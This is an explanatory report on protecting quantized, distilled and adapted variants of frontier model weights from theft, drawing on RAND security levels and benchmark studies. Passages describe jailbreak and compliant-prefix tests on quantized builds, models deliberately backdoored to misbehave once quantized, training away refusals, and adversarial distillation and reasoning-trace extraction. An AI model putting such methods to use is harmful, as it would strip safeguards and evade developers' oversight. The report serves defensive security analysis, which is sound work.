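# Protecting quantized, distilled and fine-tuned variants of frontier AI models

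## What model weights are, and how one model becomes many files

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, consists of a program and a very long list of numbers called weights or parameters. The program uses the weights to calculate a prediction of the next token, a word or part of a word, in a piece of text. The weights start out random. During training, a cluster of computers feeds text through the model, compares each prediction with the actual next token, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After enough repetitions, the weights hold the model's abilities, and anyone who has them and suitable hardware can run the model without the developer.

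Frontier models are those that match or exceed the most capable models of their day. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND that supplies much of the field's vocabulary, concentrates on their weights because these are expensive to produce and easy to use. The weights are the product of all the computing time, data and improvements in method that went into a model. They are also easier to guard than the model's architecture (the layout of its computations), which an engineer can memorise. A set of weights is a huge file, and most people who use a model need only its answers.

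Developers seldom keep only one such file. They use one full frontier model, the parent model, to make others: compressed versions that are cheaper to run, smaller models that imitate it, versions with more or fewer safeguards, and versions adapted for a single customer. Any model file derived from a parent is a variant. The protected set consists of the files whose theft would matter enough to need strong security, and the practical problem is deciding which variants belong in it.

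Suppose a parent model has 1 trillion weights and its developer stores each one in 16 bits, or 2 bytes. The file then takes up 2 terabytes. This size is plausible, since RAND noted in 2024 that some frontier models already took up a terabyte or more.

### Stealing a model and misusing a product

A person who wants harmful help from a commercial model normally has to send the request to the developer's own computers, through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software exchange text with the model. The developer has trained the model to refuse some requests, and can also screen requests and answers with separate models called classifiers. The developer can close an account or repair a weakness within days. RAND advises developers with serious security needs to look for patterns across each user's sessions and across all users, so that they can detect an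 attacker who spreads the work over many false accounts.

None of this stops a thief who has the weights. The thief runs the model on their own machines, so the developer can't log the questions, ban an account or repair the stolen copy. Trained refusals give little protection either. In *Security*, a talk on data centres and weights, the security researcher Thiergart (2025) pointed out that whoever steals the weights can undo the safety training the developer added before release.

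Stealing the weights also spares a thief the cost of training. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with an estimate of less than half a cent per thousand tokens for running an existing model. According to RAND, a thief who has the weights needs only the computing power to run them and the model's architecture, which the thief may be able to infer from the structure of the weights.

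That estimate somewhat understates the difficulty for an amateur. The price of half a cent per thousand tokens applies only to someone with the right machines, and the largest models do not fit on one chip. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, splits its models across tens of chips or more. A criminal group or a state can rent or buy such hardware, but a lone hacker with a 2-terabyte file may be unable to run it. Smaller variants of a model need less hardware, which is one reason they deserve separate attention.

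Leaks are also permanent, whereas a developer who discovers misuse of a product can still stop it. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It relied on press reports about a Meta language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024.

An attacker can also send a model enormous numbers of questions through its normal interface and train an imitation on the answers. RAND lists this among the ways to steal a model, although the developer's monitoring covers that interface and has some chance of catching the attack.

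### Attacker classes and security levels

How much protection a file needs depends on who might try to steal it. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and the AI companies, and listed 38 ways to reach a model's weights, from stolen passwords to armed break-ins. It then sorted attackers into five classes of operational capacity (OC1 to OC5) and defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each of which should stop the class with the same number. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a newer RAND report, reprints the definitions unchanged.

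| Attacker class | Scale of one operation | Typical attackers | Level that should stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Professional hackers working opportunistically | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with real access | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
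| OC4 | 100 specialists, one year, up to $10 million, with state infrastructure | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | SL5 |

Each level includes all the controls of the levels below it. SL1 and SL2 consist of ordinary good practice applied thoroughly. SL3 shifts the emphasis to insiders, and employees can no longer read the weights directly. SL4 keeps the weights on physically separate machines, with hardware limits on how fast data can leave. SL5 isolates the weights completely from any network, except for the copies that answer users. RAND thought that protecting those copies would require new kinds of hardware that still had to be developed. It considered SL5 impossible to achieve in 2024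 and expected that companies would need help from national security agencies to reach it.

The experts agreed closely on what SL1 and SL2 require, but much less on the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The levels are best read as a calibrated summary of professional opinion, and RAND declined to call them a standard.

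There is little public information about which security levels companies have reached. Thiergart, who co-leads a cross-industry task force that is trying to make SL5 an available option, estimated in May 2025 that most frontier laboratories had nearly finished SL2 and were working towards SL3, with a few starting on parts of SL4 and some well behind. This was her own impression from dealing with the companies. She also said that some weights were still on researchers' own hardware, including laptops. The SL2 benchmark forbids this, so any laboratory where it was true had not finished SL2.

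### Copies, access and compression

The laptops are part of a larger problem. One of RAND's 38 routes to the weights is to bypass the defences around the main copy by finding another copy that is less well guarded. This may be a backup, a duplicate that a researcher made for an afternoon's work and forgot, or a training checkpoint. Checkpoints are snapshots of the weights that the training software saves at intervals so that a crash does not destroy weeks of progress. Attackers reached Uber's user data in a similar way, through database backups in a secondary environment with weaker security.

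The remedy is to keep fewer copies and give fewer people access to them. At SL2, a company keeps its weights only on servers, and either prevents stray copies or regularly searches its network for them. At SL3, it keeps them in a small number of centrally managed locations, and making another full copy requires approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer. RAND also recommended that no more than 100 people be able to run arbitrary code on the weights, even through an interface that limits how much data comes out; that no more than 50 have free access inside an isolated network; and that no more than 20 be able to make copies. Some of the experts wanted to cut total access to the low tens of people, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable.

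These caps depend on a definition of "the weights." A company that applied them separately to each of thirty variants could technically comply even if several hundred people were able to copy some version of the model.

Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits, and models still perform decently at 4 bits per weight. RAND therefore advises companies to assume that a thief will take only 4 bits of each weight, even if the company itself works at full precision. This shrinks the example model from 2 terabytes to 500 gigabytes. Many large models also use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only some of the weights are used to produce each token. According to RAND, even a quarter of such a model's file might give a thief dangerous capabilities. Because more shortcuts of this kind will probably be found, RAND recommends treating a model as at least ten times smaller than it is, which means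 200 gigabytes or less for the example model.

The passage is about how to set limits on outgoing data, but the reasoning also applies to files that a developer compresses itself. If a thief would be satisfied with making a 4-bit copy, one that already exists on a server is also worth stealing. According to the same passage, limiting the flow of data might stop working as a defence at all if much smaller models acquire capabilities that would be dangerous in the wrong hands.

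The 2024 report gives less direct guidance on the rest of the family. The environments it says need protection include the research systems where staff fine-tune models (train them further on a smaller, chosen set of data) and the public API, where customers do the same. It excludes models whose weights are not critical to secure and relies on risk assessment to identify them, though it notes that such assessment is a young discipline. It suggests that companies might protect potentially risky models by default until someone has assessed them. Applied to variants, this would be a demanding rule, since every new file derived from a dangerous model would need the parent's level of protection until tests showed that less would be safe.

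The organisation's newer work also considers the theft of algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, writing in July 2026, include quantization and distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) among these insights. They explain that a thief can run and fine-tune a stolen weight file immediately, with no research of their own. A stolen insight gives the thief nothing to run, but it can improve every model they build afterwards if they have the computing power and staff to use it. Access to weights can also reveal some of the innovations behind them. The researchers conclude that a company must protect its models before it can protect the insights they embody. A variant with harmless capabilities could therefore still reveal how the developer built its parent.

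### From one training run to a family of files

The example model is first pretrained on a vast body of text in a long and costly run. This produces a pretrained checkpoint, 2 terabytes of weights for a model with broad knowledge but no particular tendency to follow instructions or refuse them. Earlier checkpoints from the same run may still be in storage, each of them a full-sized file.

Further training then makes the model useful, usually producing two versions. The safety-trained version follows instructions but declines harmful ones, and it eventually reaches the public. The helpful-only version follows instructions and has no training to refuse. Laboratories want it for testing, since testers learn little about whether a model could assist with a weapon if it refuses to answer. Both versions are the same size as the parent and have its knowledge.

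The safety-trained version now has to serve perhaps millions of users at an affordable cost. Engineers prepare versions of the model for particular kinds of chip, called serving builds, and often quantize them in the process. If the example company uses three kinds of chip and offers two levels of precision on each, it has six builds of a single model, and it sends identical copies of each build to many machines in many places. Extra copies give a thief more places to steal from but, unlike a new build, don't change what the thief would get.

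Most companies want a faster model as well as the full-sized one. They can make it by distillation, which trains a smaller student model to imitate the outputs of the full-sized teacher. The student has its own weights, which need not share any numbers with the teacher's, so a search for copies of the teacher's file would not find it.

Finally, customers such as banks or hospitals may have the model fine-tuned on their own examples. The result can be a complete new set of weights or an adapter, a small file of extra weights that changes how the base model behaves and is useless without that model. The most common kind of adapter is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). A developer can also permanently add an adapter to the full weights, producing a merged model that is as large as the parent and can run on its own.

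Public evidence for this sequence is patchy because laboratories say little about their production systems. The best first-hand account of the serving stage is Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), which explains why Claude's answers deteriorated that August and September. Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's graphics processors and Google's TPUs, and sells it through its own API and through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. Each kind of chip needs its own optimizations, and the company holds them all to strict standards of equivalence so that users get the same quality everywhere.

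The faults show how separate these deployments are. A misconfiguration on the TPU servers behind Anthropic's own API occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, but it did not affect customers who reached Claude through Amazon or Google. Another fault sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for very long inputs. In the worst hour, on 31 August, this affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Together, the three faults affected five named models, all in service at the same time.

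This account is good evidence for many deployments, and so for many copies in several companies' data centres. It is weaker evidence for quantized variants. Anthropic describes calculating next-token probabilities in 16-bit arithmetic, with some steps at 32 bits, but does not mention 8-bit or 4-bit weights. The company also says it never lowers the model's quality because of demand. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe quantization and distillation as ways to cut cost and delay at the deployment stage, but they do not specify which laboratories use which technique on which models.

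### Three tests for a variant

Variants this different need to be compared using the same questions. Three cover most of the comparison, and each variant can do well on one and badly on another.

The capability test is whether the variant keeps the parent's dangerous capabilities. These are the abilities that would make a theft a public danger, such as real help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The test depends on the variant's absolute level of capability. A variant that has lost a third of its parent's skill may still be above the danger line if the parent was far above it, and a perfect copy of a harmless model is harmless. A refusal does not show that a model lacks a capability, because a thief can remove refusals with further training. A fair measurement therefore removes them before testing the model.

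The disclosure test is whether a variant reveals information about its parent or someone's private data. A file that keeps the parent's full structure shows how the developer arranged its computations. A student model reveals some of its teacher's behaviour. A model trained on a hospital's records may reproduce parts of them, harming patients who had no part in building it. A variant can fail this test without being dangerous under the capability test, and the remedies may differ.

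The theft test is how easily someone could steal the variant and run it. That depends on the variant's size, how many machines, people and outside companies have access to it, what hardware the thief would need to run it, and whether the file works alone. An adapter is the easiest variant to smuggle out, but it is also the least useful unless the thief already has the base model or can download it.

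The parent model is the baseline for judging its variants. It has every dangerous capability the developer found in it, and stealing it exposes the whole model. Its only protection on the three tests is its size, which makes theft harder because 2 terabytes are slow to move unnoticed and need many chips to run. Most commercial changes to a model weaken this protection, because they make the model smaller and cheaper and put it in more places.

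## Quantized serving builds

Rounding a model's weights to fewer bits loses information, so a thief might gain less from a quantized build than from its parent. The difference depends mainly on how many bits the developer keeps for each weight.

### How the rounding works

Quantization software takes a group of neighbouring weights and divides the range they cover into equal steps. The size of one step is the scale, s. The software then replaces each weight w with a whole number:

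q = round(w / s)

The file stores q, which is w / s rounded to the nearest whole number, and the chip that runs the model uses q × s in place of the original weight w. Rounding changes w / s by at most one half, so the error in the weight is at most s/2.

Suppose the weights in a group lie between −0.8 and 0.8, and one of them is 0.30. With 8 bits, q can run from −127 to 127, so s = 0.8/127, or about 0.0063. Dividing 0.30 by s gives 47.6, which rounds to 48, and the chip turns this back into about 0.302. With 4 bits, q runs only from −7 to 7, so s is about 0.114. Dividing 0.30 by s then gives 2.6, which rounds to 3, and the chip uses about 0.343. The weight is off by less than 1% at 8 bits and by about 14% at 4 bits.

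The file must also hold the scales. In the default 4-bit format that Kaya (2026) tested in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, every 64 weights share a scale and an offset, which brings the total to 4.5 bits per weight. At that rate, the example model of 1 trillion weights takes about 560 gigabytes, compared with 2 terabytes for its parent.

A 14% error in a single weight usually matters little, because the model calculates each intermediate value by adding up thousands of products of weights and inputs. Some weights are slightly too high and others slightly too low, so most of the error cancels. For example, if 4,096 weights on the 4-bit scale above are each multiplied by an input of 1, the sum would be off by 234 if every error were as large as possible and in the same direction. If the errors are random, the sum will typically be off by about 2,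 because the total of n independent errors grows only with the square root of n. At 8 bits, the typical error in the sum is about 0.12.

The cancellation works less well when one input is much larger than the rest. Kurtić, Marques and colleagues (2024) note in *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?* that some of a model's intermediate values (activations) are up to 100 times the average, which makes them hard to round. To reduce the error, developers can use methods such as GPTQ and AWQ, which run sample text through the model and use the results to choose better roundings. They can also leave sensitive layers at higher precision. For *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA searched for the best mixture of 4-bit, 8-bit and 16-bit operations that averaged at most 4.75 bits, and the resulting build kept a median of 99.8% of the original's accuracy.

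### The main formats

Most comparisons use BF16, a 16-bit format, as the baseline. The usual 8-bit formats are FP8, which uses floating-point numbers, and INT8, which uses the whole numbers described above. Both normally round the activations as well as the weights. GPTQ and AWQ produce INT4 builds, which store the weights in 4 bits but keep the activations at 16 bits.

Two newer formats, NVFP4 and MXFP4, use 4-bit floating-point numbers. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips run NVFP4 directly, and MXFP4 is the native format of gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight models. On laptops and phones, people mostly run 4-bit copies. Kaya notes that third parties often make these copies with a single command. A common choice is Q4_K_M, a llama.cpp format that averages about 5 bits per weight.

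Outsiders know less about the formats companies use for closed frontier models. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera et al., 2026) cites RAND for the view that developers commonly serve models at a half or even a quarter of their full size, but it names no companies. The measurements below therefore come from open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

### How much ability survives

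Models keep almost all of their capability when quantized to 8 bits. Kurtić and colleagues ran more than 500,000 evaluations on Meta's Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion weights, and found FP8 essentially lossless at every size. On a set of harder academic tests, the largest model averaged 48.7 in both BF16 and FP8, and 48.2 in INT4. Those models are now two years old, but newer results look similar. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares builds of one model on 22 benchmarks covering coding, reasoning, search and general ability. On average, the FP8 build scored 0.03 points higher than BF16, and the NVFP4 build scored 0.45 points lower. The NVFP4 build scored lower than BF16 on 16 of the 22 benchmarks, so the loss is probably real, though very small.

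Smaller models lose somewhat more accuracy. *Twice as Fast, Until It Isn't* (2026), a review of published results for models with 9 to 20 billion weights, reports that 4-bit builds lose 0.43 to 1.43 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and up to about 4 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the same pattern for the smallest Llama 3.1 model in NVFP4, which lost 1.3 points on MMLU and 3.8 on GSM8K. Knowledge tests are therefore poor evidence that a build has kept its skill at mathematics or code.

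Dangerous capabilities are likely to depend on long chains of reasoning and action, where an early mistake can spoil everything that follows. Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, tested models trained to reason step by step. One of their hardest tests was the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students. A model with 30 billion weights did about as well at 4 bits as at 16. At 3 bits its score depended heavily on the rounding method, and a model with 4 billion weights did badly with every method they tried. The AIME has only 30 questions, so each answer is worth 3.3 points and only large drops mean much. The quantized models also reasoned longer before answering. With one 3-bit method, the smaller model wrote almost four times as much as the original, which would slow a thief down even where the answers stayed correct.

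*NariQ* (Kim, 2026) collects results that the company Unsloth published for builds of Qwen3.8-27B, a model from Alibaba with 27 billion weights. One 3-bit build scored within a point of the original on the AIME (96.9% against 97.7%) but solved only 63% as many tasks on DeepSWE, a set of 113 software engineering tasks that each take an AI agent about 150 tool calls and 50 minutes on average. Most of the loss did not show up on the AIME, which is difficult but short.

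*Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on a dangerous capability. Each model received the source code of a real program and a description of a known security flaw, and had to produce an input that crashed the flawed version but not the repaired one. Each build attempted ten tasks three times. Qwen3.5 27B succeeded about equally often at 16, 8 and 4 bits, while its file shrank from 54 gigabytes to 14. With 30 attempts per build, a true loss of ten percentage points could easily have gone unnoticed. A second model succeeded in 14 attempts at 16 bits, 18 at 8 bits and 15 at 4 bits, which gives some idea of the noise.

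| Model and test | Source | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, HumanEval programming problems | Kurtić and colleagues | 86.8% | 87.0% | 85.1% | not tested |
| Qwen3-30B, AIME 2025 | Lian and colleagues | 86.7% | not tested | 83.3–86.7% | 63.3–83.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | Lian and colleagues | 76.7% | not tested | 50.0–80.0% | 20.0–63.3% |
| Qwen3.5 27B, security flaws reproduced in 30 attempts | García-Carrasco and colleagues | 18 | 17 | 19 | not tested |
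| Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSWE tasks solved out of 113 | Unsloth's figures, in Kim | 45.7 | not given | 41.0 | 29.0 at 3.0 bits; 14.5 at 2.3 bits |
| Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSWE tasks solved out of 113 | Kim's own builds | 44 | not tested | not tested | 47 at 3.0 bits; 33 at 2.0 bits |

Serious quality loss generally begins below 4 bits, but at higher bit widths in small models and on long tasks. *Right On Q* (2026) gives the likely reason for long tasks. A model that reasons at length builds on its own earlier output for thousands of tokens, so small errors compound into wrong or unfinished solutions.

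There is some contrary evidence at 4 bits. García-Carrasco and colleagues cite an evaluation by Dong and others in which 4-bit builds lost only 1% to 3% on tool use but 10% to 15% on realistic applications. None of the studies in the table measured help with biological weapons. It seems reasonable to guess that such help survives rounding as well as coding ability does, given how little scores on knowledge tests fall at 4 bits.

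The 3-bit boundary is also moving lower. Kim's own method adjusts the rounding using text that the full-precision model wrote while working as an agent, and gives more bits to the parts of the model where errors do the most harm. The resulting builds performed about as well as the original at 3.0 and 2.5 bits per weight, and clearly worse only at 2.0. Kim both developed and tested the method, used a single model and ran each DeepSWE task once, so the result needs replication. If it holds, a developer with the parent model and a good method could make a 2.5-bit build that is about as dangerous as the parent and less than a sixth of its size.

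The benchmark results may overstate how much quality a thief loses. Part of the loss in FP8 and NVFP4 builds comes from rounding the activations while the model runs. The stolen file contains only the weights, so a thief who accepts slower answers could run them with 16-bit activations and avoid that part of the loss.

### Rebuilding the parent

A thief can't recover the parent's exact weights from a quantized copy. At 4 bits, the software in the example stores every weight between about 0.286 and 0.400 as the number 3, so someone who reads the 3 can't tell that the original weight was 0.30. The 8-bit copy narrows the range to between 0.299 and 0.306. A thief who stole several builds with different scales could combine the ranges to estimate the weights a little more closely, but still not exactly.

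Few thieves would need the original weights. The quantized copy runs as it is, and at 4 bits or more it does nearly everything the parent does. It can also be trained further. Brown and colleagues compressed a small model to 1.15 bits per weight, far more severely than any serving build. They then recovered nearly all of its MMLU score by training it on about 0.01% as much text as its original training used. Random weights given the same training scored no better than chance, so the ability came from the compressed file.

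*Right On Q* also describes training that restores much of the reasoning lost at 2 and 3 bits. The training is a form of distillation, so it needs a teacher model, which a thief with only the quantized file would have to find elsewhere.

The digits lost in quantization would matter to a rival who wanted to resume the parent model's training exactly where the developer stopped, or to study small details of how that training went. Their absence wouldn't hinder someone who wanted to use the model for cyberattacks.

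### Changes in refusals

Quantization almost never makes a model more capable, so a developer can treat the parent model's results on dangerous-capability tests as a rough upper limit for its quantized builds. The parent's safety behaviour sets no such limit, because rounding can make a model refuse more or less often and can bring back knowledge that the developer had trained it to lose.

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested whether a build that still writes well can be assumed to be safe. The study covered 51 combinations of model and format across six models with up to about 7 billion weights. Each build answered ordinary prompts, which were scored automatically for quality, and harmful requests, which another AI model marked as refused or answered. In ten builds, quality held or nearly held while refusals fell by 11 to 68 percentage points. Seven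 of the 11 GPTQ and AWQ builds were among these ten. The worst case was a 4-bit GPTQ build of Llama 3.2 1B, whose quality score rose while its refusals fell sharply. No Q4_K_M build changed its refusal rate by more than 3 points, according to the AI judge. All ten cases remained after a second AI judge relabelled 11,470 answers, but no human checked them.

Kaya later ran a study to find out why such audits disagree, comparing three chat models of 3 to 4 billion weights with their quantized builds and registering the main tests in advance. In one setting, the test software wrote the first eight tokens of a compliant reply to a harmful request, and the model continued from there. The 4-bit build of Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful content in 24.2% of cases, compared with 18.0% for the original. Based on human labels, the increase was larger, at 19.4 points, with an uncertainty range of 6 to 33 points.

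In the other setting, the models received 400 jailbreak prompts, which are requests worded to get around refusals. Llama 3.2 3B's compliance moved the opposite way, falling from 45.0% at full precision to 34.8% at 4 bits. The 4-bit build also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so the drop wasn't a useful safety improvement. The third model showed no significant change in either setting, and neither did any of the 8-bit builds.

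Kaya then added other errors to the original weights. Shuffled rounding errors and random noise of the same size had, on average, close to zero effect on refusals. Reversing the sign of the real errors reversed the effect, and scaling them changed it roughly in proportion. The change in refusals therefore came from the particular pattern of rounding errors in that build. Neither the number of bits nor the build's general quality predicted it. Q4_K_M builds of the two affected models showed no shift, even though they use about as many bits as some builds that did.

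The two studies found opposite effects on Llama 3.2 3B. Kadadekar found that its GPTQ and AWQ builds refused plainly worded harmful requests 21 and 23 percentage points less often, while Kaya's default 4-bit build refused jailbreaks more often. The studies used different prompts and quantization tools, so the findings are compatible, but they make it hard to predict how the next build will behave. Both studies used small models. A frontier model may well be more stable, but a developer can only find out by testing each build against its parent. Kaya suggests including an 8-bit build as a control, since even harmless rounding changed the verdict on 3% to 10% of individual prompts.

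The problem can also be caused deliberately. Both studies cite work by Egashira and colleagues, who constructed models that behave well at full precision and badly once someone quantizes them. A company that tests only the full-precision file would miss this kind of sabotage.

These changes matter more for the product than for theft, since a thief can train the refusals away in any case.

### The three tests applied

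An 8-bit or 4-bit build typically scores no more than a few points below its parent on the capability test. A build might therefore fall below the danger threshold only if its parent is just above it, and this would be hard to prove when ordinary test noise is as large as the loss. For builds at 3 bits or fewer, the result depends on the quantization method. Before giving such a build weaker protection, a developer would have to remove its refusals, train it further as a thief would, and then test it on long tasks.

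A quantized build discloses almost as much as its parent model. It has the same layers, connections and dimensions, and an approximate value for nearly every one of the parent's weights. It also reveals how the developer quantizes its models, which RAND's newer report counts among the insights worth protecting.

A quantized build is a greater theft risk than its parent because it is a half to a quarter of the size and needs fewer chips to run. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives eight GPUs as the smallest deployment for the BF16 version of its model, and four for the FP8 and NVFP4 versions. The build also has to sit on the machines that answer users, whereas the 16-bit original can stay in isolated storage once the builds exist. Isolating the original still keeps the exact weights from competitors, but it does little to reduce the danger from a stolen build. Any quantized build of a dangerous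 parent therefore belongs in the protected set at the parent's security level, unless tests of that build show that it has lost the dangerous capability.

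## Distilled smaller models

A distilled model (the student) learns its own weights by imitating the parent (its teacher), whereas a quantized build contains the parent's weights, slightly rounded. The student can therefore be any size and need not share the parent's architecture. If the developer distils the example model into a student with 30 billion weights, the student takes up 60 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, or 3% of the parent's 2 terabytes.

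### How a student learns

The developer starts with a large set of prompts, such as programming tasks or exam questions. The teacher answers each one, and the developer saves the answers, usually after throwing out the bad ones. The developer then trains the student to predict each next token of the saved answers, as in pretraining.

The training software measures the mismatch between the student's predictions and those tokens with a loss function, a number that training tries to make as small as possible. For an answer of n tokens, the loss is

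L_text = −(1/n) × Σ log p_S(x_t)

Here x_t is the teacher's token at position t, p_S(x_t) is the probability the student gave to that token, and the sum runs over all n positions. The loss is zero only if the student gave probability 1 to every token the teacher wrote. AI Engineer, a website for people who build AI software, explains that during this training the student always predicts from the teacher's earlier tokens, never from its own. The student therefore gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes.

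A developer who runs the teacher can use its probabilities as well as its text. Before writing a token, the teacher calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The student can learn to match all of them by minimising a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

L_prob = Σ p_T(v) × log( p_T(v) / p_S(v) )

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and p_T(v) is the teacher's probability for it.

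Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is". The teacher gives Canberra 90%, Sydney 7% and Melbourne 3%, while the student gives them 50%, 40% and 10%. Training on the recorded answer "Canberra" starts with a loss of −log 0.5, or 0.69, and pushes the student towards giving Canberra 100%. Training on the teacher's probabilities starts with a loss of 0.37, which reaches zero when the student matches all three numbers. The student therefore also learns how much probability the teacher gave each answer, including the wrong ones.

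Developers often flatten both sets of probabilities first, by dividing the raw scores behind them by a number T, called the temperature. With T = 2, the teacher's 90%, 7% and 3% become about 68%, 19% and 12%, so the less likely tokens count for more. A common way to combine the two kinds of training is

L = a × L_text + (1 − a) × T² × L_prob

where a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the balance. The factor T² makes up for the weaker training signal that flattened probabilities give.

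Current models usually reason at length before they answer, so a developer can train a student on the teacher's reasoning traces or only on its final answers. For a hard mathematics problem, the final answer may be a single number, which doesn't show the student how to reach it. The reasoning trace for the same problem may run to thousands of tokens, each of which adds a term to the loss and shows part of the method. This is why companies hide the exact traces from users and show them a summary.

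A teacher model can also grade the student's work. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the teacher does the scoring, the student picks up the teacher's judgement without ever copying its text.

### Inside and outside the laboratory

Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes Anthropic as saying that frontier laboratories routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers. An outsider can use the same method by buying access to the teacher model and collecting its answers. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* calls this adversarial distillation when it is systematic and the teacher's owner has not authorised it.

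What differs most is the training material each can get.

| Training material | A laboratory with its own model | An outsider with a paid account |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Yes, in any quantity | Yes, until the developer closes the account |
| Summaries of the reasoning | Yes | Yes, where the product shows them |
| Exact reasoning traces | Yes | Only by defeating the developer's protections |
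| Probabilities for every token | Yes | No, though some interfaces show a few of the likeliest tokens |
| Grades for the student's attempts | Yes | Yes, by asking for them |

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that the capability of an outsider's student model depends partly on how many outputs the outsider can collect and how much computing power is available for training. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that the outsider doesn't need access to the weights, and so avoids the defences American companies have built to guard them.

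The protection needed depends on who distils the model. A laboratory that distils its own model has another set of weights to protect. When an outsider does it, the student model is already beyond the developer's control, and the developer can only try to protect the outputs used to train it.

### How much capability reaches the student

The most direct evidence on a dangerous capability comes from an internal study in OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026), designed to measure how much extra cyber capability a student gains from seeing the teacher's exact reasoning. Every training run started from the same pretrained student model, so that differences in the results would reflect the training data. The teacher worked on programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. One student learned from the teacher's final responses, reasoning summaries and interactions with software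 tools, all of which a user can normally see. The other had access to the exact reasoning traces.

Both students went through supervised fine-tuning on recorded text, then further reinforcement learning. After the fine-tuning, the student with the exact traces generally did better on cybersecurity benchmarks, as Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), a Spanish newspaper account, adds that this lead largely disappeared after the reinforcement learning. The student with the exact traces stayed ahead only when it could use the largest amount of computing power tested, and the student that had seen only summaries did better when both had less.

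OpenAI took the results to suggest that protecting the traces can limit the transfer of cyberattack capabilities, but the results only partly support this. The traces helped at the largest computing budget, which a well-funded attacker would use, whereas at the smaller budgets the visible material was enough to produce the better student. The study also compares one student with another, so it is weak evidence of how much ability both had already gained from the visible outputs. OpenAI has commercial as well as safety reasons to protect its traces.

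In an independent study, *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers usually test a defence immediately after distillation, as if the attacker would then stop training. When the team added reinforcement learning, some defences that had seemed effective failed. Students trained on data easily obtained from current APIs improved their reasoning as much as students trained on full hidden traces, which take more sophisticated attacks to extract.

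Distillers without access to the hidden traces can train a model to write plausible reasoning that connects a question, a summary and an answer, and then teach the student with this reconstructed text. Javaheri and colleagues conclude that a defence is probably ineffective if it leaks enough information to reconstruct approximate traces. In OpenAI's own tests, the average success rate of automated attempts to extract the reasoning behind an earlier prompt fell from 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. This improvement protects the exact traces, but its value is limited because legitimate users still need the answers, which can be used to reconstruct approximate ones.

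A stronger teacher doesn't guarantee a better student, however. *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes experiments in which Qwen models became less capable after fine-tuning on outputs from Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, both stronger than the students. A line fitted to the results predicted substantial losses even when teacher and student performed equally well. The losses were only weakly related to how unusual the teacher's text looked to the student. Much of this training used general chat responses, so the finding doesn't rule out gains from long worked solutions to hard problems. But it does mean that an outsider can't expect to get a frontier model just by buying a large number of answers.

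A distilled model's gains may also owe less to its teacher than they seem to. Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026), in *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, on financial reasoning from the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Flash. The student improved, but a second copy, trained on answers it had corrected itself after hints about its mistakes, improved just as much in every repetition. The self-taught copy scored 83.61% on a financial reasoning test, slightly above the 81.93% of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that cost 160 times as much per query. Yu and colleagues work for a company that sells such models, and they capped every answer at 8,000 tokens, which may have hurt models that reason at greater length. Still, the self-taught copy was a useful control, because without it they would have credited DeepSeek's model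 with the whole gain.

### Hidden traits and missing safeguards

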